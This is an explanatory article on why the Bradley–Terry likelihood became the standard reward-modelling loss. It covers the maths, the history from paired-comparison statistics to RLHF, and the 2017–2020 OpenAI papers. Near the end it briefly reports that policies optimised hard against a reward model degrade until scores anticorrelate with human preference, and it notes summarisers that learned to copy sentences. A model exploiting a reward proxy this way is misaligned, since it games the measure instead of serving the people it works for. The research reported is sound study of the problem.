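# Why the Bradley–Terry likelihood became the standard reward-modeling loss

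## What is the Bradley–Terry loss?

The Bradley–Terry loss is the standard objective for training a reward model, a neural network that takes an AI system's output, such as a paragraph of text, and returns a single number meant to track human preference. People seldom score outputs themselves. They usually choose the better of two, and the loss is used to fit the model's scores to many of these choices. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, call this the most commonly adopted model for learning preferences, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the majority of preference training for language models relies on it.

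A rater who can't say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say with confidence which of two answers is more accurate (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In some domains, they found that comparisons were easier to give than absolute scores and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

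### Where the loss sits in training

A reward model is used to train a better-behaved AI system, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For language models, RLHF has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages, starting from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text. In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and training on these taught the model to follow instructions. In the second, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward model to the resulting comparisons. The third stage needed no further human labels. The language model wrote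 answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained in this stage the policy.

Left to itself, the third stage tends to go wrong. The reward model has seen only a limited range of outputs, and a policy that chases its score can drift into text where the score no longer means much. So the developers charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after the first stage. With π for the current policy, π_ref for the reference policy, x for the prompt and y for the answer, the quantity to maximise becomes

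R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, so the term is called the KL penalty. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made some answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so that answer must score 0.23 higher to offset the penalty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) included the term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep it close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on.

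Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of the training that follows a language model's initial training, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training still covers style and the many qualities that no program can check.

### The model in two forms

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength p. When someone compares items i and j, the probability that they prefer i is i's share of the combined strength:

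P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

If one summary has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the model predicts that people will choose the stronger one three times in four.

A neural network's raw output can be any real number, positive or negative, so reward modelling uses a second form. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i):

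P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The reward gap, r_i − r_j, equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer i, so each extra point multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72. In a passage from their 1952 paper, quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, Bradley and Terry had already advised readers to use logarithms to judge differences between items, because the logarithms lie on a linear scale.

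The idea predates Bradley and Terry. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* proposed measuring psychological values, including opinions on disputed public issues, through comparisons. In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the ratio formula as a way of rating chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes the roughly 25 years before their rediscovery as mostly dormant for the field. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, still in use today, are closely related to the model.

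### From the model to the loss

Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison, let r_w be the score of the output the person preferred and r_l the score of the other. The model gives the observed choice a probability of σ(r_w − r_l). Treating the comparisons as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising, which is what training software expects. The contribution of one comparison is then

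loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l),

and this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Some papers print it as log(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)), which is the same quantity. In code it takes one line: subtract the two scores, apply a log-sigmoid function, negate, and average over the batch.

The logarithm has to come before the averaging because, as Lambert warns, maximising the average probability is a different objective. If the model gives an observed choice a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the average probability hardly changes, but the logarithm drops by 2.3, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

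This loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classifiers. A spam filter, for example, produces one number per email and passes it through σ. A reward model scores each output separately and passes the difference between the two scores through σ. Zhao calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Cross-entropy also handles ties. When a rater judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label equally between them, which pulls the reward gap towards zero.

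### A worked example

If two answers to the same prompt score 1.5 and 0.5, the reward gap is 1. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.731, the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. The strength form gives the same probability, e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5) ≈ 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) ≈ 0.731.

If the person comparing the answers prefers the first, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If they prefer the second, which the model gave a probability of only 0.269, the loss is 1.313. The two losses always differ by exactly the size of the gap between the scores.

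| Gap in favour of the first answer | Predicted probability that people prefer it | Loss if they do | Loss if they prefer the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 |

Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. For this loss the gradient is short:

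∂loss/∂r_w = −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)),  ∂loss/∂r_l = 1 − σ(r_w − r_l).

Training moves against the gradient, so the preferred output's score goes up, the other's goes down, and both move by the same amount. That amount is the probability the model had given to the choice the person did not make. In the example, if the person prefers the first answer, the push is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. Applied directly to the scores with a step size of one, it takes them from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.769 and 0.231, and the predicted probability rises to about 0.82. If the person prefers the second answer, the push is 0.731. The scores become 0.769 and 1.231, and the order flips after a single comparison. (In a real network the step changes shared parameters and not the scores themselves, so other outputs' scores move too.)

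Training therefore concentrates on the comparisons the model currently gets wrong and gives little weight to those it already predicts well. Feng and colleagues restore this weighting in a newer kind of reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring. Earlier training methods for such models weighted every comparison equally, and by their account the models overfitted the easy comparisons and learned too little from the hard ones. The weight can never exceed 1, which limits the influence of any one mislabelled pair, however large the gap between its scores.

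Suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The 70 comparisons favoring A widen the reward gap between the answers, each with weight 1 − σ, and the other 30 narrow it, each with weight σ. These effects cancel when σ, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A, equals 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A flexible enough network with enough data would settle there, so its predicted probability would match the observed share.

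### Only differences count

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 1 and the prediction at 0.731, so the loss and its gradient don't change. The same is true of any constant because, as Zhao shows, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The constant can differ between prompts, since raters only compare answers to the same prompt.

A reward model's raw score has no natural zero. A score of 2 does not mean that an answer is good, and an answer scoring 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer scoring 1 on another. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen and by the behaviour it leads to, not by treating its scores as absolute measures of value. Developers choose the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang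 and colleagues did the same with their contractors' example answers.

Adding a constant to the score of every possible answer to a prompt does not change the best policy in the third stage of RLHF, because it raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Scaling the scores does have an effect. Doubling scores of 1.5 and 0.5 doubles the gap between them and raises the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881. It also halves the effective weight of the KL penalty, because the rewards double while β stays the same.

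### The assumption, the link function and the objective

People use "Bradley–Terry" to mean three different things, and much of the argument over whether the loss should be the standard depends on which one they mean.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each output has a hidden score, and that the probability of someone preferring one output to another is exactly σ of the difference between their scores. This is an empirical claim about human choice, and it can be false. One consequence, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good, is that odds must multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Real raters' preferences may not follow this rule. Boltzmann-rational choice, a theory of noisy decision-making from economics and psychology, would make the claim true, but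 many who use the model do not rely on that theory. Zhao describes the model as a deliberately minimal approximation that does not require human values to be a single number, let alone a logistic one.

The link function converts the gap between two rewards into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, but a model can give each output one hidden score and use a different curve. The probit model, which descends from Thurstone, uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a more general framework in which each output's score is uncertain. The Bradley–Terry formula appears in that framework only when the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one.

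Finally, the training objective can be used without accepting the claim about choice, because any set of comparisons gives a loss and a gradient. Feng and colleagues note that researchers often call the formula a pairwise logistic objective and don't mention Bradley or Terry. For a single pair, the best score gap is still the log odds of the observed choices, as in the 70-to-30 case above. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states that those log odds equal the difference between two true rewards if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. Without the assumption, there may be no single set of scores that reproduces the log odds of every pair. The fitted scores are then a compromise, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) characterises as the nearest Bradley–Terry model to the true probabilities.

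## Why did deep reinforcement learning adopt it in 2017?

By 2017, researchers had been training models on pairwise comparisons for more than a decade and had several ways to turn a preference into a training signal. The Bradley–Terry loss was one of them, but few reinforcement learning researchers had used it.

### Two precedents from 2005

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave every item a hidden value and started from an error-free rule: a person prefers item v to item u whenever v has the higher value. They then added random noise to both values, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference between two such noises is also normal, with standard deviation √2·s, so the rule becomes

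P(v preferred to u) = Φ( (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2·s) ),

where f(v) is the value of v and Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. This is the probit model, and its loss is −log Φ where Bradley–Terry has −log σ.

They modeled the values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar items tend to have similar values. It estimates each value and how uncertain that estimate is. They proved that finding the most probable values is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one, though the computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items. They noted in a footnote that any noise distribution would do in principle, and they did not argue that human errors follow a normal distribution. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends this approach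 to people who cannot tell two close options apart.

The logistic curve had its own precedent in web search. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) trained a neural network called RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 documents for each. The network scored each document separately, because reading documents in pairs would have been too slow for many applications. Burges and colleagues passed the difference between two scores through σ and applied cross-entropy, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss when one document should clearly rank above the other. For ties, they set the target probability to one half.

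The researchers who adopted the loss in 2017 expected it to handle noisy labels better than squared error, because it grows only linearly as the network becomes more wrong. They also liked that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so confidence builds. If A is preferred to B with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.6, then A is preferred to C with probability of about 0.69.

Burges and colleagues did not think of RankNet as a Bradley–Terry model. They cited Bradley and Terry only to call the assumption of underlying strengths too restrictive. Their example was a ranking in which A certainly beats B, B certainly beats C, and A certainly beats C. If A certainly beats B, B must have a strength of zero, and then B cannot beat C. RankNet's logistic function cannot reach a probability of 1 with finite scores either, but in training the loss keeps pushing the scores apart. RankNet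 shows that people could use the formula as a training objective while rejecting the model of choice behind it.

### Robots that learned from comparisons

When people judge behaviour in reinforcement learning, they judge trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, were motivated by robot swarms, whose designer may recognise good group behaviour but be unable to write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. In their method, the robot performs, an expert judges whether the new run beats the best earlier one, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert wants. They tested it on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

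The learner measured the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states during a run, and scored the run by a weighted sum of those shares. It learned the weights with a ranking support vector machine, whose loss for a reward gap d is max(0, 1 − d). This hinge loss is zero when the preferred run leads by at least 1, and rises linearly as the gap falls below that. It involves no probabilities, so it does not model how often the expert errs.

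A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) kept the hinge loss in *APRIL* and improved the choice of which run to show next. They tested the method with a simulated expert on two problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 comparisons, it caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and had received an expert's run at the start.

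Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole runs with short snippets, which they thought people would find easier to judge. Both snippets in a pair began from the same state. They assumed that the expert has a target behaviour in mind and tends to favour the snippet closer to it. They used Chu and Ghahramani's probit to turn the difference in closeness into a probability. The method learned the target behaviour on all four benchmarks. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones. But the expert was a program that answered according to the model's own assumptions, so the experiments could not show whether people answer that way.

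Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, named the normal-noise model and the Luce–Shepard model, which gives the logistic curve, as the usual options, but used neither. In their model, the expert never errs when the reward gap between two runs exceeds a threshold δ. Within the threshold, the probability of preferring the better run rises linearly with the gap, so with δ = 1 a gap of 0.5 gives 0.75. They worried that one unusually large mistake could make the learner rule out the right answer, so they let δ vary from one comparison to the next, anywhere between zero and a maximum M. They justified the model by noting that M is easy to interpret, since it is in the same units as the reward, and that the resulting formula has a closed form.

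The field had also used a logistic term before 2017. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) mixed two likelihoods, a logistic curve and a step function that is 1 when the scores agree with the expert and 0 when they do not. With n comparisons in the data, the step function had a weight of (n − 1)/n and the logistic curve 1/n. The logistic curve was included to favour wider gaps among scores that satisfied the same number of preferences.

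Wirth and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Survey*, tabulated seven losses and likelihoods used in preference-based reinforcement learning. The hinge loss had the most entries, and the plain logistic likelihood had one, from Christiano and colleagues.

| Work | Loss or probability for a reward gap d | How the researchers fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011, and Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Loss max(0, 1 − d) | Quadratic programming |
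| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Probability Φ(d/s) | Random sampling of policies |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Straight line from 0 to 1, averaged over thresholds | Random sampling of weights |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Step function plus a small logistic term | Random sampling of weights |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Logistic curve, with a correction for random answers | Gradient descent on a neural network |

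### What Christiano and colleagues built

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to bring learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the actions. They credited the basic approach to Akrour and colleagues and said their way of questioning people closely followed Wilson and colleagues, but they took their likelihood from neither. Earlier methods had mostly worked on small problems with hand-built features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games in which the network saw only the screen.

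Their system ran three processes at once. An agent acted in the environment and tried to maximise the reward that a second network, the reward predictor, assigned to its behaviour. The system sent pairs of clips of that behaviour to a person to compare, and the reward predictor trained on the growing database of comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as they had, using less than ten times as much human time. When clips were very short, raters still needed a while just to understand the scene, so Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length beyond which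 judging time grew in proportion to the clip.

The reward predictor scores each moment, but the person judges a whole clip. Equation 1 of the paper connects the two by adding up the predicted rewards within each clip. With S₁ and S₂ for the two sums,

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = σ(S₁ − S₂).

An Atari clip had 25 time steps. If the predictor gives every step of the first clip a reward of 0.06 and every step of the second 0.02, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, which again gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first clip. One judgment trains 50 predictions, and the agent gets the step-by-step reward that reinforcement-learning algorithms expect. The plain sum assumes that the person does not care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and said that weighting by time would also have been reasonable.

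The system recorded a tie as half a label for each clip, and it dropped the pair when the person clicked "can't tell". This excluded the cases that a single score per clip handles worst, and we can't tell how common they were from a model trained on the remaining pairs.

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on its own random sample of the database, drawn with replacement. They normalised each predictor's output and averaged the results. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the predictors disagreed most.

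Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread before passing them to the agent, reasoning that the scale was arbitrary for their purpose. In the Bradley–Terry model, the zero point is arbitrary but the scale is not, because differences between scores are log odds. Rescaling kept the relative sizes of the fitted scores, but their differences could no longer be read as log odds.

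### The reasons they gave

Christiano and colleagues derive the formula, their equation 1, by interpreting the learned reward as a hidden quantity that explains a person's judgments and assuming that the probability of choosing a clip depends exponentially on its summed reward. They offer no data on human choices to support this assumption.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the formula as an application of the Bradley–Terry model for estimating scores from pairwise preferences, and as a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Under this rule, named after the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, people choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total strength of all the options. For two clips, where each clip's strength is the exponential of its summed reward, this share is equation 1. The paper also compares rewards to Elo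 ratings in chess. Just as a difference in Elo points estimates the chance that one player beats another, a difference in predicted reward estimates the chance that a person chooses one clip over another.

These remarks give the formula's source but no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The Luce–Shepard rule is a theory of noisy choice, but Akrour and colleagues had cited the same rule three years earlier and set it aside for a model that was easier to calibrate. The Elo comparison supports predicting choices from score differences, but a normal curve does that equally well. Christiano and colleagues cited Wilson and colleagues' paper several times without mentioning that it used a probit, and they did not cite RankNet or Chu and Ghahramani.

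Any fuller explanation is inference. A large neural network needs a loss with a useful gradient, which rules out a step function. The hinge loss has a gradient but gives no probabilities, so there would have been no obvious way to add an error rate for human raters. The logistic curve provides both. The paper describes equation 1 as a softmax, which neural-network programmers already used every day for classification, and this familiarity may well have influenced the choice. The probit also yields probabilities, and Chu and Ghahramani had published its gradient in 2005, so the reasons for preferring the logistic curve to it were habit and convenience.

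### A 10% chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues did not train on equation 1 as it stands. They assumed that on 10% of occasions the person answers at random, choosing each clip with probability one half. The predicted probability then becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 × σ(S₁ − S₂) + 0.05.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, so the predicted preference stays between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the reward gap. The paper explains that raters have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fade to zero as the difference between the clips becomes extreme. In the pure Bradley–Terry model, that probability does approach zero, falling to about one in 22,000 at a reward gap of 10. The paper reports no measurement to support the 10% figure.

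The correction matters most when the person's answer contradicts a confident prediction. The table gives the gap in favour of the clip the person chose, so a negative gap means the model predicted the other answer. "Push" is the size of the gradient on each clip's summed reward.

| Gap in favour of the chosen clip | Probability, pure Bradley–Terry | Probability, corrected | Push, pure Bradley–Terry | Push, corrected |
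|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.056 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.093 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.292 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The corrected push peaks at about 0.63, when the chosen clip trails by about 1.5, and then shrinks as answers become more surprising, instead of continuing to rise towards 1. An answer that contradicts a gap of 5 has about a ninth of the influence it had before the correction, because under the corrected model it is probably a mistake. This limits the damage from mistaken answers, but it also makes correct answers slow to change a predictor that is confidently wrong.

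The fitted rewards also change. In the earlier case of 70 raters out of 100, the gap is 0.96 instead of 0.85, because some of the disagreement now counts as random error. If more than 95 out of 100 agree, no finite gap is large enough to match that rate, so training keeps widening the gap until other comparisons or the penalty on large network weights limit it.

Strictly, the link function in the 2017 system was a squeezed logistic curve, not the Bradley–Terry one, so odds no longer multiply along a chain. With reward gaps of 1 between A and B and between B and C, the corrected model gives odds of 2.42 to 1 for each pair. The product of those odds is 5.88 to 1, but the model gives 5.36 to 1 for A over C.

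### What the experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and then measured how much of the hidden reward the agent earned. They compared training on human preferences with training on preferences from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

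On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the method did slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave the agent more guidance by crediting behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did better. Raters for that task were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped.

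Those instructions limit what the robotics results can show about human choice. Raters had written rules for each task, such as judging first by how far the robot moved to the right and using its height as a tie-breaker. These rules were close to the hidden reward, so the raters' choices were much easier for any preference model to capture than matters of taste would be. The human results also came from a single run per task, and one author supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

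Atari was harder. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and the results were mixed:

- On BeamRider and Pong, synthetic answers matched or came close to the true reward with only 3,300 comparisons.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic answers eventually got near that level, but more slowly. With human answers the Qbert agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
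- On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, the agents improved a great deal and never caught up.
- On Enduro, a driving game, human raters beat the true reward. They rewarded any progress towards passing another car, whereas an agent exploring at random seldom manages to pass one.

On most of the games, human answers did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse.

The team also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for an Atari run. The paper's main claim was that human feedback had become affordable for deep reinforcement learning, and this claim did not depend on the exact shape of the link function.

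### What the ablations tested, and what they left out

Christiano and colleagues ran six ablations, each removing or replacing one part of the system to see how much it contributed. The six changes were choosing the questions at random, using one predictor instead of three, collecting all the comparisons at the start, removing one form of regularisation, replacing clips with single moments (on the robots only), and replacing comparisons with scores. Collecting all the comparisons at the start noticeably worsened the results. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless volleys.

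The last ablation bears most directly on the loss. A synthetic rater gave the total true reward of each clip, and the predictor was trained to match it by minimising squared error. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from these scores, even though a score contains more information than a choice. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the widely varying size of the true rewards, which made them harder to predict than which of two clips was better. On Atari they had clipped the rewards, so the predictor effectively only had to get the sign right. There the two methods gave clearly different results from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

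This is evidence for training on comparisons instead of scores when scores vary a lot in size, but not for choosing the logistic curve over other ways of learning from comparisons. None of the six ablations replaced the curve with a probit, a hinge loss or any other alternative. None removed the 10% correction either, although the paper lists it among the modifications that early experiments had found helpful and that the ablations would analyse.

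The ablations would have been a poor test of the noise model anyway, because they all used the synthetic rater, which never made mistakes. The true probability that such a rater prefers a given clip is always 0, 1 or, in a tie, one half, so both the logistic curve and the 10% error rate misdescribe it. The predictor still learned useful rewards from these answers by ordering the clips correctly, without an accurate model of human error.

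None of the conference's three reviewers asked about the likelihood either. Two thought the paper by Christiano and colleagues was a modest extension of earlier methods, and one of them considered it too similar to the 2016 work by Wirth and colleagues. The third, who recommended acceptance, suspected that people judge clips by something closer to long-term value than to immediate reward. That concern is about what the scores measure and would apply under any link function.

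## How did it become the default for language models?

The loss reached language models in 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al.) applied the 2017 method to OpenAI's GPT-2. Three of its eight authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the 2017 paper, which used the loss on robots and Atari games. The team picked tasks that no program could score well: continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and summarising news articles and Reddit posts.

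### One choice out of four

Christiano and colleagues had shown people two clips at a time. Ziegler and colleagues showed their raters a prompt and four possible continuations and asked for the best one. Reading the prompt takes time, and more options spread that cost over more information. If r_0 to r_3 are the four scores and r_b is the score of the text the rater picked, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3)) ].

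This loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss when there are two options, and it follows Luce's choice rule when there are four. Suppose the four scores are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The model then gives the first text a 55% chance of winning. If the rater picks that text, the loss is 0.60. Training raises the text's score in proportion to 0.45 and lowers the other three in proportion to their predicted chances of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12. The pick changes all four scores but doesn't show how the rater would rank the three rejected texts.

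This formula omits the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues had built into theirs, even though the raters were noisy. Two raters who saw the same four texts picked the same one 38% of the time for cheerfulness and 46% of the time for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% for guessing. Pairs of the researchers agreed only about 60% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues explained why they asked raters to choose between texts instead of scoring them. In an earlier version, raters had scored each text from 1 to 10, which caused several problems. Good raters often used the scale differently, so their scores had to be normalised. When most scores were around 7 or 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing model's output. Experiments on synthetic tasks had also suggested that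 comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. These are good reasons to collect comparisons, but they don't favour Bradley–Terry over a probit or hinge loss.

Training on 5,000 choices was enough to change a model's style. Raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of tests for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Summarization went less well, because even after 60,000 choices the models mostly copied. They lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters still preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the quality of the data had limited their results. For its next paper, OpenAI therefore overhauled the labelling but kept the reward-modelling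 approach.

### A test against regression

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared the pairwise loss with an alternative. They wanted a better reward for summarisation than ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. They used an existing dataset of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary from −1 to 1, and the researchers treated the average rating as the truth.

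They trained the same networks with two losses. The regression loss was the squared difference between the predicted score and the average rating. For the pairwise loss, they turned the five summaries of each article into ten pairs, labelled the higher-rated one as preferred, and applied cross-entropy to e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)), where r_i is the predicted score of summary i. The formula is Bradley and Terry's, but the paper calls it only a cross-entropy or preference loss.

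The pairwise loss gave a higher rank correlation with human ratings than regression in all six network designs, by 0.007 to 0.059. In the best design, the correlation rose from 0.487 to 0.505, but Böhm and colleagues did not claim a statistically significant advantage for that design. Linear correlation was slightly lower with the pairwise loss in two of the six designs. They attributed the advantage in rank correlation to the loss training the network to get preferences right, which leads to a more precise ranking.

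The result is some evidence for training on the order of ratings instead of their values, though the dataset was small and the gains were modest. The pairwise loss also ignored how far apart the ratings were, so a pair whose average ratings differed by 0.2 counted as much as a pair that differed by 2. The experiment compared this loss only with regression, so it leaves open whether a pairwise loss with a different curve would have done as well.

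The learned reward mattered more than the choice between the losses. When the researchers used the learned reward instead of ROUGE to train a summariser that rewrites sentences, raters preferred its summaries on 75% of 20 documents and the ROUGE-trained version's on 15%.

### Two options and a scale in log-odds

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project established the form of the loss that later work copied. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 pairwise comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained a reward model on them with the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l). They trained the raters closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected the data in large batches. On a subset of the comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

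Stiennon and colleagues traced the method to learning to rank, the branch of search-engine research that produced RankNet, and cited Tie-Yan Liu's 2011 textbook on it. Christiano and colleagues had traced the same formula to Bradley and Terry, to Luce and Shepard, and to chess ratings, but none of those names appears in the 2020 paper's reference list. Stiennon and colleagues did cite a paper on "reward-rational choice", a theory that treats human feedback as noisy rational choice. They cited it when listing kinds of feedback beyond binary comparisons that researchers could explore, not to justify their loss.

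Raters marked each comparison on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. When the researchers filtered out the less confident judgments, the reward model became less accurate. Those judgments were less informative than the confident ones but still useful for training.

Raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean each rater had an 83% chance of choosing the better summary, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6 in the Bradley–Terry model. This is a rough guide, because agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on the easiest.

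Stiennon and colleagues also read the scores as log-odds, and used them to check a decision about their data. They had removed very short and very long reference summaries, which the reward model later scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept. A rater choosing between a typical summary from each group would therefore be e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as likely to pick the kept one.

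This reading depends on how a team treats the scores after training. Ziegler and colleagues had lost it by rescaling their scores, as Christiano and colleagues had, and Stiennon and colleagues kept it by only shifting theirs. The size of the gaps then matters in reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would strike the best balance between a reward r and a KL penalty of size β:

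π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Stiennon and colleagues set β at 0.05, so a reward gap of 0.5 would make the ideal policy favour the better summary by an extra factor of e^10, or about 22,000, although raters would choose it only 62% of the time. Real training stops well short of the ideal, but a mild human preference can still become an overwhelming one in the trained model.

Reward-model scores also need to stay reliable when a model is optimised against them, but they become unreliable. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised increasingly hard against an early reward model, raters judged that the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

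### Anthropic keeps one loss for everything

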